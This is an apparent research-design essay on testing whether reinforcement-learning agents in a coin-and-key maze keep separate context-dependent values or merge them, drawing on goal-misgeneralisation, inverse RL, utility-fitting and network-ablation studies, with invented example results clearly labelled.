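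In a third of the conflict levels, the two objects are equally far from the start. The coin is nearer in another third and the key is nearer in the rest, by the same range of distances. The shortest route to each object must not pass through the other. Agents can still pick up an object by accident, especially if they wander. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured this by making one of the objects invisible. Their agents stepped on the invisible object about 20 per cent of the time on the way to the visible one, so the researchers treated an 80 per cent choice rate as a full preference. Their mazes were only 5 by 5, so the larger maze needs its own baseline.

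Agents also favour some features over others for reasons unrelated to reward. Brown and Young's agents tended to generalise by shape more than by colour, and an X shape had the strongest influence. Half the runs in each condition should therefore reverse the rule, so that keys earn reward in red rooms and coins in blue ones. If agents prefer the coin in both halves, its round shape is the likely cause. If they prefer whichever object was rewarded in red rooms, the cause is the training schedule.

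### When the reward requires a choice

If every training room contains a single object, an agent can earn full reward by fetching whatever it finds, without having to tell coins from keys. If it then treats the two alike in a conflict level, that shows what training favours when one rule is enough, but not that two values would have failed to last if the agent had needed both.

If some training rooms contain both objects and only the one matching the frame gives reward, an agent that ignores colour loses reward. An agent that always takes the nearer object would be right in about half of these rooms, so it would lose about 0.5 per cent of the available reward if they make up 1 per cent of training, and about 5 per cent if they make up 10 per cent. At 100 per cent, no preference that ignores colour could come close to full reward, so it would be no surprise if the agent's choices depended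 on colour.

The most informative settings are therefore low, such as 0, 1 and 10 per cent. If values stay separate at 0 per cent, that would be strong evidence for shard theory's claim that reinforcement ties values to contexts, because the reward doesn't require separate values. Merging at 10 per cent would be strong evidence of a tendency towards broader values, since merging reduces the agent's reward there. All the test levels use layouts that never appeared in training. Agents trained at 0 per cent will never have seen two objects in the same room, while the others will have seen such rooms with different walls. None of the agents will have seen conflict levels without a coloured frame.

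The share should stay fixed throughout training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried methods that give the agent more of the levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible return. In the corner maze, all of these methods prevented goal misgeneralisation when only 1 per cent of the original levels were distinguishing. They would suit this experiment poorly, because an agent that neglected keys would receive more blue rooms, which would counteract the takeover the experiment is meant to detect. They can also fail when estimates of the best possible return are poor. In keys and chests, one of them did worse than drawing levels at random.

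### Conditions and cost

| Factor | Settings | Where it is varied |
|---|---|---|
| Feature shared by coin and key | Both gold, or gold and silver | Main grid |
| Training rooms with both objects | 0, 1 or 10 per cent | Main grid |
| Red and blue rooms | 50:50 or 80:20 | Main grid |
| Order of training | Mixed or in blocks | Extra runs |
| Network size | Full, or a quarter of the channels in each layer | Extra runs |
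| Learning algorithm | PPO or DreamerV3 | Extra runs |

The main grid has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 conditions, or 120 runs with 10 seeds each. Crossing all six factors would take 960 runs. It takes fewer runs to change the last three factors one at a time, starting from PPO with the full network, mixed training, equal numbers of red and blue rooms, and 1 per cent of rooms with both objects. Testing each change with gold and with silver keys adds 20 runs per factor, or 60 in total.

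The 80:20 setting tests whether the temporary decline in key-seeking seen in the three-weight model also occurs in a real network. If the model is right, the decline should appear only in runs that include rooms with both objects, and it may be small even in those runs.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's runs of 10 million steps took about 40 minutes each on a graphics processor (GPU). At that rate, the 120 runs in the main grid would need 80 GPU hours, or 240 if the larger maze takes three times as long to train. Langosco and colleagues' full-size game took about 30 GPU hours per run, so 120 runs would need 3,600. Testing 50 checkpoints per run on 1,000 levels each would add only 60 to 120 million steps to the 1.2 billion used for training, if most episodes last 10 to 20 steps.

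Ten seeds per condition are enough for comparisons across the whole grid, but not within a single pair of conditions. Suppose values merge in half the runs with gold keys and a quarter of those with silver keys. Across the grid, with 60 runs of each kind, that difference is about 2.9 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. Within a single pair, with 10 runs each, it is only 1.2 standard errors. Pooling the runs also assumes that the shared colour matters about equally in every condition, but it may well matter less when the agent must choose in more rooms.

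The main grid could miss rare outcomes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents that differed only in their seed and found several that behaved unlike any other, including a highly capable agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one run in 500 develops an unusual arrangement of values, the main grid has only about a 21 per cent chance of containing one.

### Forgetting and limited capacity

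Training in blocks, with only red rooms for a while and then only blue ones, may cause forgetting. Updates in the blue rooms can overwrite weights that coin-seeking depends on, even if the agent never has to choose between a coin and a key. An agent tested at the end of a blue block might then ignore coins, which would look as if its value for keys had displaced its value for coins.

In Brown and Young's mazes, the values agents learned in the first stage persisted. When the goals of the two stages shared a feature, agents valued that feature more than if it had appeared only in the second stage, and they valued the second goal's other feature much less than they would have without the overlap. Swapping the stages could significantly change the final values.

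An agent trained first on gold coins may therefore learn to find gold keys by their colour and learn little about their shape. It would then seem to have merged its values, although it might have kept them separate if it had been trained on both objects from the start. To check this, half the blocked runs should begin with red rooms and half with blue ones, and all of them should end with a mixed stage in which both objects give reward. If the agent returns to seeking coins in that stage much faster than it first learned to, much of that learning probably survived the blue block.

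A small network might merge values because it lacks the capacity for two. To rule this out, the researcher can train each size of network in mazes where every room contains both objects and only the matching one gives reward. A network that earns nearly full reward there can choose by colour, so its size alone can't explain a failure to do so elsewhere. Even small networks may have enough capacity. One of the maze researchers reports that a version of the cheese-seeking network with a quarter of the channels in each layer still learned to reach the cheese every time in training. But that network had only one rewarded target, so the coin-and-key game still needs its own check.

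### Would a model-based learner behave differently?

PPO learns directly from what happens to the agent. DreamerV3, a model-based algorithm, also learns to predict how the environment will respond to its actions, then trains its policy on the predicted episodes. A reader of the maze study suspected that the split between cheese and corner reflected a weak learning method, and that DreamerV3 would behave more like an agent that simply maximises reward. He offered even odds that it would reach the cheese in over 90 per cent of test mazes, compared with the 69 per cent he gave for the original network, and a one in five chance that it would do so in over 99 per cent.

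One of the maze researchers replied that he would be somewhat surprised by a rate above 90 per cent and very surprised by one above 99. He agreed that DreamerV3 would probably learn faster, but expected it to keep missing the cheese in some unfamiliar mazes. He said his prediction would be different if the agent used its model to plan while playing, and the reader answered that DreamerV3 does no such search when it acts. Both thought a researcher could probably still find something like the cheese vector inside it. Neither had tested these predictions.

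Even a rate of 95 per cent would not show how many values the agent has. It might have a single goal, or it might also have a corner value that is too weak to determine its behaviour very often. A learned model does not remove the ambiguity in the training levels either. If the cheese is always near the top right, the model can predict reward from the cheese, the location or both.

Langosco and colleagues found a related problem in the critic, which also predicts reward. In the platform game, their agent's critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not the coin was there. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent walked through it in all 114 trials where it reached the wall, even though the critic gave its highest value to the position just before the wall. The policy and the critic had learned different proxies from the same rewards, so adding another predictor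 could add another proxy.

The coin-and-key maze would allow a fairer comparison, because both algorithms can train on identical levels and both objects give reward. The researcher should compare the agents when they earn equal reward as well as after equal numbers of steps, since a faster learner may only be further along in training. DreamerV3's model has to predict the grids that mark round and long objects, so it will probably represent coins and keys separately, whichever the agent pursues. An intervention meant to count the agent's values would therefore have to target the policy network, which receives the model's output and chooses the moves.

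## Behavioural tests repeated during training

Choices are easy to record, so a researcher can give every saved checkpoint of the coin-and-key agent the same tests and see when a pattern appears or fades. Four tests seem most useful: blending the colour of the frame, introducing a new object, withdrawing one of the rewards, and estimating how many reward functions underlie the agent's choices. The agent should play the same layouts at every checkpoint, so that easier mazes can't explain a change in its choices, and its weights should stay fixed during testing. All the choice rates below for this agent are invented to show what each pattern would look like.

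### Lost skill or lost preference?

An agent that stops reaching keys may no longer pursue them, or it may have become worse at getting around walls. Each test should therefore record whether the agent reaches the coin first, the key first, or neither within 200 steps. Brown and Young kept the same three counts and gave "neither" a fixed score of zero alongside the scores of the objects. If the coin has score c and the key has score k, their model puts the chance of reaching the coin first at

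e^c / (e^c + e^k + 1)

Suppose c is 3 and k is 1. The agent reaches the coin first in 84 per cent of episodes, the key in 11 per cent and neither in 4 per cent. If further training then damages navigation and lowers both scores by 3, the coin's share falls to 47 per cent and the key's to 6 per cent, while "neither" rises to 47 per cent. The agent still reaches the coin first about seven times as often as the key, but someone who counted only coins would think that coin-seeking had collapsed.

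Both scores would also drop if the agent lost interest in both objects. The length of its routes gives some help in distinguishing this from a loss of skill. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured skill by mean episode length, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent in their small mazes and 96 for one that moved at random. They warn that the mean can mislead, because an agent that solves most levels quickly and gets stuck in the rest might have a mean of 200 and a median of 4. In the larger coin-and-key maze, it would be better to compare each completed route with the shortest possible one. If the agent completes fewer routes but those remain direct, lost preference becomes the more likely explanation, though an agent that fails only in the hardest mazes would produce the same pattern.

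### Blending the frame from red to blue

The frame around the maze has 40 squares. In a conflict level, the researcher can make 40, 30, 20, 10 or none of them red and the rest blue, so every grid still contains only zeros and ones. Playing 200 layouts with each of the five frames takes 1,000 episodes per checkpoint. About 67 layouts fall into each distance group (coin nearer, key nearer, equally far), so a choice rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

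The table gives invented percentages of episodes in which the agent takes the coin first, leaving out those in which it reaches neither object.

| Outcome | Nearer object | 40 red | 30 red | 20 red | 10 red | 0 red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | Coin | 96 | 94 | 70 | 12 | 6 |
| Coexistence | Key | 94 | 88 | 30 | 6 | 4 |
| Takeover by the coin value | Coin | 97 | 97 | 96 | 96 | 95 |
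| Takeover by the coin value | Key | 93 | 92 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
| Merging | Coin | 89 | 88 | 89 | 88 | 89 |
| Merging | Key | 11 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 11 |

Only the coexistence curves switch steeply from coin to key, and distance matters mainly in the middle of them, where neither value dominates.

Tracking where the curve crosses 50 per cent from checkpoint to checkpoint is useful because a crossing point that keeps moving towards blue would be an early sign of takeover, visible while the agent still chooses keys in fully blue rooms. As an example, in the earlier formula, the coin gate could close evenly from 1 to 0.1 as the frame turns blue, while the key gate opens evenly from 0.1 to 1. At equal distances, the curve would then cross at half blue if the two values are equally strong, at about 81 per cent blue if the coin value is three times as strong, and only when the whole frame is blue if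 it is ten times as strong.

The steepness of the curve is harder to interpret, because the curve can become much steeper even if the gates don't change. With those same gates and two values of strength 2, the agent takes the coin in 86, 71, 50, 29 and 14 per cent of episodes across the five frames. Raising both strengths to 6 changes the second figure to 94 per cent and the fourth to 6 per cent. A sharper switch late in training therefore doesn't show that the values have become more closely tied to their contexts.

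A gradual curve is ambiguous too. If the network uses the colour of only one corner of the frame, it treats each level as entirely red or entirely blue, and averaging over random arrangements of the coloured squares turns a sharp switch into a gradual curve. The researcher can check for this by rearranging the squares in the same maze. If the choice flips with the arrangement, the network relies on only a few squares.

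The most serious weakness is that agents trained without two-object rooms may have two values that coexist without depending on the frame. If the two are equally strong, the agent will take the nearer object on every frame, just as a merged agent would. A flat curve near the coin could also occur if the agent has a key value that is always outweighed by the coin value, so the researcher also needs levels with a key and no coin.

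### A new object and its look-alikes

In the version where coins and keys are both gold, if coin-seeking and key-seeking have merged into a value for gold objects, the agent should fetch a gold object it has never seen, such as a gold star. But the star is the same colour as the coin, so the agent might approach it only because its network does not distinguish the two.

A control object should share as much as possible with the coin without being gold. The researcher can use a colourless disc, which activates only the round grid. The equivalent for keys is a colourless rod, which activates only the long grid. A silver control would not work in this version, because the silver grid stays empty throughout training.

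At each checkpoint, the agent meets the star, the disc and the rod one at a time in rooms with a red frame, a blue frame or no frame. If it has one value for gold objects, it should fetch the star in all three rooms and mostly ignore the disc and the rod. If confusion with the coin explains its behaviour, it should fetch the disc about as readily as the star in red rooms. If the coin value has taken over, it should treat the star and the disc as partial coins in every room and show little interest in the rod.

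A network may treat one object as more similar to its training target than another, even if each shares one feature with the target. Brown and Young fitted a matrix of similarities between features to their agents' choices. For an agent that starts with no preferences and trains on a red cross, their model implies that a blue cross gets about 63 per cent of the red cross's value and a red ring only about 25 per cent, because shape counts for far more than colour in those networks. Features that look unrelated can also affect each other. In the same model, training on diamonds makes agents value filled circles more, although no agent trained on a circle.

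The coin-and-key researcher could measure the imbalance by training some agents on coins alone and others on keys alone. If agents trained on both rewards favour the star over the disc and rod by a much wider margin than the single-reward agents do, the shared colour has gained importance. But two separate values that both rely on gold could produce the same margin, so tests in rooms without a frame remain better evidence.

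A new-object test can mislead when the researcher misjudges what the network sees. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents trained on a yellow line usually preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels of an image, so an agent can learn to detect its target through either one, and which it uses is arbitrary. An agent that uses the green channel still sees a green line, but a red line on a black background is invisible to it. Across 100 agents trained on black backgrounds, the choice between a green and a red line accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how strongly they preferred the gem to the red line. One exception preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the gem, perhaps because it had also learned something about shape.

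The test also can't detect a value broader than the experimenter had in mind. An agent that goes to any object will fetch the star, the disc and the rod, which could be mistaken for confusion. In the grid format, an object with none of the trained features would be invisible, so there is no obvious way to distinguish this broader value from confusion using the agent's choices alone.

### Withdrawing one reward

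The withdrawal test adapts outcome devaluation, a standard method in research on animal learning. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, rats learned two actions, one for grain pellets and one for sucrose pellets. Each rat then had free access to one of the foods for an hour, which made that food less attractive. Immediately afterwards, the rats could perform both actions for ten minutes, but neither produced food. An animal that acts to obtain a particular outcome should favour the action that had produced the other food. The rats in *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* did so in a similar test, whether or not they had received cocaine.

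The test has to be unrewarded because the animal could otherwise learn during it that the action now leads to unwanted food. It also has to be short. *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding* limited it to ten minutes so that mice would learn little from the absence of reward. That experiment did not control for general fullness, which, according to the paper, might itself have reduced lever pressing. *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism* controlled for fullness by also testing the same mice after they had filled up on ordinary food.

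Most of these precautions have a counterpart for the maze agent:

| Control in animals | Counterpart in the maze |
|---|---|
| The animal fills up on a different food before another test | Another copy of the agent trains in the same rooms with the reward kept |
| No food arrives during the test | The weights stay fixed during the test |
| A second test devalues the other food | Further copies lose the reward for coins instead |
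| Free access to both foods afterwards confirms the devaluation | Levels with a lone key confirm that key-seeking has fallen |

A rat, however, can change its behaviour without ever experiencing that the lever now yields unwanted food. A maze agent with fixed weights has no hunger to satisfy, so the researcher can change what a key is worth to it only by training it further. (The agents with internal levels that Dulberg and colleagues built are an exception, since an experimenter could set one level to its target.) The maze test therefore measures how far new learning about keys spreads to coins. It doesn't show whether the agent acts for the sake of an outcome, as devaluation tests in animals are designed to do.

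At each checkpoint, the researcher makes two copies of the agent and trains both in blue rooms with a lone key. One copy still earns the reward and the other earns nothing. Red rooms should not appear in this extra training, because the reward for coins would repair coin-seeking while the researcher was trying to measure the damage. Any forgetting that comes from leaving out red rooms should affect both copies roughly equally. The spread of the change is then

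spread = (fall in coin-seeking) / (fall in key-seeking)

where each fall is the difference between the copy that kept the reward and the one that lost it.

Suppose the copy that kept the reward reaches keys in 94 per cent of episodes and coins in 90 per cent, while the other copy reaches keys in 45 per cent. If the other copy still reaches coins in 86 per cent, the spread is 4/49, or about 0.08, which suggests coexistence. If it reaches coins in 48 per cent, the spread is 42/49, or about 0.86, as one would expect if the values had merged. If the coin value had completely taken over, withdrawing the reward for keys would change little, but withdrawing the reward for coins would affect most of what the agent still pursues.

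Withdrawing a reward may do little to reduce the behaviour it trained. Without a critic, unrewarded episodes leave the weights unchanged. With a critic, key-seeking falls only until the critic predicts zero reward, and may still be common by then. Training until key-seeking has fallen by a fixed amount, such as half, is therefore better than training for a fixed number of steps. The comparison copy should train for just as long. If key-seeking never falls far enough, the test is uninformative at that checkpoint.

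The extra training can also create the separation it is supposed to detect. All its rooms have blue frames, so an agent with one merged value might learn only that nothing is worth fetching in blue rooms. It would still seek coins in red rooms, and the spread would wrongly suggest two values. Testing keys in rooms without a frame can help detect this. If the agent still fetches them as readily as before, it has probably learned something about blue frames and little about keys. Measuring the spread at several points during the extra training would also help, because the earliest changes depend most on the values the checkpoint already had, although they are also the smallest and noisiest.

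In Brown and Young's mazes, agents' performance often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered rapidly. In some runs it didn't drop at all, because the new goal had a feature the agent had already come to pursue. Since agents can change quickly under a new reward, the researcher should discard the copies after each test and continue the main run from the untouched checkpoint.

### Estimating the number of reward functions

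The fourth test uses the agent's recorded routes to estimate how many reward functions guided it, so it needs no new rooms or retraining. Inverse reinforcement learning usually infers a single reward function, but multiple-intention versions allow several and estimate which one was guiding the agent at each moment.

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, tested such a method on a simulated agent whose intentions they knew. The agent moved around a 5 by 5 grid and either headed for a destination or gave up and returned to the start. The method alternates between estimating how likely each move is under each intention and refitting each intention's reward function to the moves that probably came from it. Fitted with two intentions, the method predicted held-out routes almost as well as the agent's true policies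 did. Fitted with only one, it recovered a blend of the two policies that was closer to the policy of heading for the destination.

Zhu and colleagues then applied the method to mice in a labyrinth with 127 locations, fitting between one and four intentions. They chose the number using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. For thirsty mice, two intentions scored best, one leading to the water and one leading back to the entrance. For mice choosing between two water spouts, two and three intentions both seemed reasonable, and the researchers chose three partly because they were easier to interpret biologically.

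Other methods don't fix the number of reward functions in advance. In *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021) estimate it together with the rewards. *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024) starts with many reward functions and merges those that produce similar behaviour. Both approaches still require a judgement about how different two patterns must be to count as separate. Zhu and colleagues note that some methods that infer the number create redundant intentions and switch rapidly between them. In *LiMIIRL*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) prove that their starting solution is near-optimal only if the patterns of behaviour are sufficiently distinct.

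In the coin-and-key maze, the researcher would fit models with one, two and three reward functions at each checkpoint and compare how well they predict held-out routes. Two functions that alternate as the frame changes would suggest coexistence. If two functions were replaced by one during training, the remaining function would suggest takeover if it rewarded only coins, or merging if it rewarded gold objects in general.

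The result depends heavily on what a single reward function may include. Suppose the agent takes the coin in 95 per cent of red conflict levels and the key in 95 per cent of blue ones. A single reward that ignores the frame can do no better than predict 50 per cent everywhere, for an average log-probability of −0.69 per choice. Two rewards that alternate with the frame achieve −0.20. A single reward that scores coins highly on red and keys highly on blue also achieves −0.20, so the problem of redescription arises in the statistics too. A single reward can also depend on earlier events as well as the current situation, like the rewards that Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) infer in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*.

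To break the tie between the single-reward and two-reward models, the researcher could fit them to choices with pure red and blue frames, then test how well they predict choices with blended frames and gold stars. Holding out more levels of the same kind won't break the tie. The researcher has to specify in advance how each model's rewards extend to the new cases. If a two-reward model predicts better, that is evidence against the single-reward models tested, but not against every possible single-reward model.

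Methods that infer hidden intentions also suit mice better than maze agents. A mouse can stay thirsty for many minutes, so its earlier movements help to predict its later ones. A network without memory, such as the cheese-seeking one, chooses each move from the current picture alone, so any "intention" must be readable from that picture. If the intention lasts for a whole episode, this may be only because the frame doesn't change, and a method that finds two persistent intentions may only be detecting the colours of the frames.

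### Measuring how goal-directed the choices are

Fitting rewards identifies what an agent might be pursuing, but it doesn't directly show how strongly the behaviour supports that goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure of this, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. They imagine an agent that tends to choose what a given utility function favours but is otherwise as random as possible, with a parameter β that sets how reliably it chooses well. They pick the β that best predicts the real agent's choices and compare the prediction with random guessing. For a single decision with n options, the score is

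max over β of the average of [ln p_β(choice) − ln(1/n)]

Their example is a mouse with cheese on either its left or its right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for guessing. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options.

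In the coin-and-key example with 95 per cent correct choices, the score for "the object that matches the frame" is about 0.49. The score for "the coin", measured over equal numbers of red and blue levels, is zero. The difference measures how much the frame helps predict the choices, so tracking both scores across checkpoints would show whether context-dependence grows or fades. If the coin value took over, the score for "the coin" would rise and the other would fall.

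The basic measure gives the same score for seeking something as for avoiding it. In a two-object level, an agent that reliably takes the coin therefore seems as goal-directed towards the key as towards the coin. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when the agent does worse than chance on the utility function, and the coin-and-key test would need this correction.

They also tried the measure in a small grid world with a cliff. The score fell as they made the agent's moves more random. When they enlarged the rewarded area, the score also fell for an agent that always acted optimally, because reaching a larger area is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. The score stayed higher when the method searched for the best-fitting utility function, because the agent always went to the nearest rewarded squares and a narrower goal fitted that behaviour well. A researcher could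 mistake this for a value becoming narrower when only the task has become easier.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on which variables the utility function can use. If it can use the agent's own moves, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. They therefore leave the moves out, and mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. The score also depends on which situations the agent visits, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early move sends them to different parts of the maze. Using fixed layouts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

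### Fitting one utility function to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied a related idea to 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that the probability of preferring x to y was

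Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts a standardised difference into a probability. Larger models' choices fitted this formula better. The largest models preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

Brown and Young's evidence for consistent rankings is fairly strong, but it reveals little about how many values produce a ranking. In their mazes, one score per object predicted most choices even though values from the first stage of training persisted. In a larger set of 298 agents, their model used training history to predict the direction of preferences and was right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a version that used only the last goal. Values from different stages of training can therefore fit on a single scale.

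The method also averages away some kinds of context-dependence. Mazeika and colleagues present each pair in both orders and combine the answers. This sensibly removes a bias towards the first option, but it also makes a model that always picks the first option look indifferent, when its choice depends on the order. Pooling the coin-and-key agent's choices over red and blue rooms would likewise make it seem not to care which object it got.

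The main results are also limited to stated preferences, which needn't match what a model does. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility somewhat more than 60 per cent of the time. Answers can also depend on the form of the question. The fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries far more than lives in others, but Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny this if asked directly. They take the fitted utilities to reveal implicit values, but the model may instead have different dispositions for forced choices and for direct questions about fairness. We can't distinguish these explanations by fitting a single utility function to the forced choices alone. A more direct test for contextual values would be to ask for the same comparisons in several settings, then check whether one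 ranking or a separate ranking for each setting better predicts held-out answers.

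## Testing for separate goals inside the network

We can't tell from the coin-and-key agent's choices whether one part of its network produces them or two, but silencing parts of a single checkpoint can help settle the question. The pattern to look for is what neuroscientists who study brain injuries call a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a different region does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, describe this pattern as the gold standard for establishing modularity. All results below for the coin-and-key agent are invented.

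### Finding parts and removing them

A part of the network can be a group of channels, a direction in the space of activations or a set of weights. Linear probes can help find channels or directions that encode the coin's position. A coin vector, built like the cheese vector, gives another direction. A sparse autoencoder may contain units that respond to only one kind of object.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, look for the weights that a trained network uses for a particular task. They freeze the network and learn a mask, which is a list of the weights to keep. Each weight starts with a 90 per cent chance of being kept. Training then favours masks that do well on the task while keeping few weights, so the remaining weights form a smaller network that can still do the task. Inverting the mask removes those weights and keeps the rest, which shows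 whether the network can do the task without them.

Training rooms are poorly suited to finding these parts because coins nearly always appear there with red frames and keys with blue ones. A difference in the network's activity between the two kinds of room could therefore reflect the object, the frame colour, or both. The researcher should instead show the network all four combinations of object and frame colour in every layout, and set aside half of the layouts for testing.

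The researcher can remove a group of channels by replacing its activations with their average over many rooms, or with the activations the network computed in the same maze without the object. The agent then plays 1,000 new layouts with only a coin and a red frame, and the same layouts with only a key and a blue frame. Conflict levels would be misleading because an agent that seeks coins less will take more keys when it has a choice, which could hide damage to key-seeking.

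Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommend comparing each removal with the removal of random components of the same size. If silencing ten random channels lowers the agent's score on coins by 50 points, a 60-point drop from silencing the ten "coin channels" is only weak evidence that those channels are specific to coins.

### A separation score

The own effect is the number of percentage points by which the agent's success falls on the target that the removed part is tied to. The cross-effect is the fall on the other target. A separation score compares the two:

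separation = 1 − (mean cross-effect / mean own effect)

A score near 1 means each part matters only for its own target, and a score near 0 means removing either part damages both pursuits about equally. The table gives the points lost in three invented networks. The last column covers a neutral task, in which the agent walks to an exit.

| Network | Part removed | Coins | Keys | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
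| A | Coin part | 60 | 5 | 3 |
| A | Key part | 4 | 55 | 2 |
| B | Coin part | 60 | 50 | 3 |
| B | Key part | 52 | 55 | 2 |
| C | Coin part | 60 | 50 | 48 |
| C | Key part | 52 | 55 | 49 |

In network A, the mean own effect is 57.5 and the mean cross-effect is 4.5, so the score is 1 − 4.5/57.5, or about 0.92. In networks B and C, the mean cross-effect is 51 and the score is about 0.11. Judged by these scores alone, B and C would both look like agents with a merged value. But the last column shows that the removals in C also ruin the agent's ability to reach the exit, so they probably damaged something all three tasks need, such as the ability to steer around walls. In B, the removals stop the agent from pursuing either object but leave its steering intact.

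This test requires adding an exit to the maze from the earlier design. A ninth grid marks the exit, which shares no features with coins or keys. In a tenth of the training rooms, the exit is the only target and gives a reward of +1. Half of these rooms have red frames and half have blue ones, so that the network doesn't associate the exit with either colour.

For network C, it would be better to discard these parts and look for others that don't affect the exit task. Subtracting the losses on the exit would leave own effects of 12 and 6 and cross-effects of 2 and 3, for a score of 0.72. But this correction assumes that the two kinds of damage add up, and the remaining differences are small.

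The exit is not perfectly neutral because the agent also earns reward there. An agent with a very broad value for reaching anything on the floor would lose all three pursuits together, like network C. The agent's movements might distinguish the two cases. An agent that can no longer steer should walk into walls more often, while one that has lost its only value should wander without hitting them.

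The score also needs a minimum own effect, perhaps 20 points, because dividing by a tiny effect gives a meaningless number. Because the score averages over both parts, it can also hide a difference between them. Suppose removing the coin part lowers coin-seeking by 60 points and key-seeking by 5, while removing the key part lowers key-seeking by 55 and coin-seeking by 50. The score is 0.52, which describes neither part well. Barez and colleagues define a specificity measure for single parts, which divides the effect on the target behaviour by the total effect on all the behaviours tested. If only coin-seeking and key-seeking are tested, specificity is 60/65, or 0.92, for the coin part and 55/105, or 0.52, for the key part. The key part may contain something that coin-seeking also depends on, such as a detector for gold objects.

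### What happens in networks trained on several tasks

Neuroscientists had already tried removals of this kind on networks that learned 20 cognitive tasks at once, with an input that specified the task. In two of the tasks, the network received two stimuli, and the input determined which one it had to judge and which to ignore, much as the frame determines which object is worth fetching. Silencing one group of units stopped the network from judging the first stimulus in context, and silencing another did the same for the second. Silencing a third group impaired performance on all the decision tasks. The network had therefore developed a separate group of units for each context and a third group that both contexts needed.

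*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) investigated why such removals have selective effects. The networks learned 15 similar tasks, many of which shared a step, such as remembering a direction or responding after a delay. They tended to use the same pattern of activity for a step in every task that included it. Silencing the units responsible for delayed responses impaired only the tasks that required a delayed response. Networks nearly ten times as large still shared patterns when trained on just two tasks, so limited capacity doesn't explain the sharing.

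These results suggest that networks may divide their work by step rather than by reward. The coin-and-key agent could have one part that locates objects and another that finds a route, with very little that belongs to coins or keys alone. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* provides similar evidence. Its 20 networks, trained on five kinds of choice, used largely overlapping directions of activity for four of them. They used a nearly separate set for the fifth, which required memory because it presented the options one after another. Fetching a coin and fetching a key are almost identical tasks, so considerable overlap would be unsurprising even in an agent with two values.

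Csordás and colleagues studied a network that had to add two pairs of numbers, each with its own inputs and outputs. One adder could have handled both pairs, but the masks for the two pairs had little in common. In a simple feedforward network, removing the weights for the first pair reduced accuracy from 100 to 20 per cent on that pair and to 94 per cent on the second. Removing the weights for the second pair reduced accuracy to 21 per cent on that pair and to 92 per cent on the first. The formula above gives a separation score of about 0.91, although both sets of weights do the same thing.

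A high score doesn't show that two values have different targets. The maze agent might have two copies of "fetch the gold object", one active with red frames and the other with blue. These copies would count as coexisting, since each survives when the other is removed, but the agent would treat new objects much as a merged agent does. To check for this, the researcher can repeat the test with the gold star after removing each part.

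In Csordás and colleagues' experiments, weight sharing depended more on whether tasks had the same inputs and outputs than on whether the tasks were similar. Networks that learned to add and multiply through the same inputs and outputs shared more weights in their first and last layers than in their middle layers. The coin-and-key agent also uses the same picture as input and the same set of moves as output for both targets, so the middle layers seem the best place to look for separate values.

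The training method can also affect how separate the parts of a network become. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained networks on five arithmetic rules, with or without a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. They measured how far the important weights in each layer served a single rule. In the deepest hidden layer, the median score was 0.277 without the penalty and 0.883 with a strong one, while the first layer remained much less specialised. Such a penalty could separate the parts for coins and keys even if the rewards stayed the same, so the researcher should use the same penalty setting in every condition.

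Most of this evidence comes from networks trained on correct answers. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* reports that its model formed similarly abstract representations under reinforcement learning, meaning roughly that it coded each feature the same way regardless of the other features. This makes it more plausible that reinforcement also produces shared representations, but doesn't show how separable the learned values would be.

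### When shared units hide separate goals

Two goals can use all the same units and still be separable. Suppose c is the pull towards coins and k is the pull towards keys. One unit carries c + k and another carries c − k. Later layers recover c by averaging the two units and k by halving their difference. Silencing either unit halves both pulls, so removing one unit at a time makes the two values look merged. But if the researcher subtracts the average of the two units from each of them, c disappears and k is unchanged.

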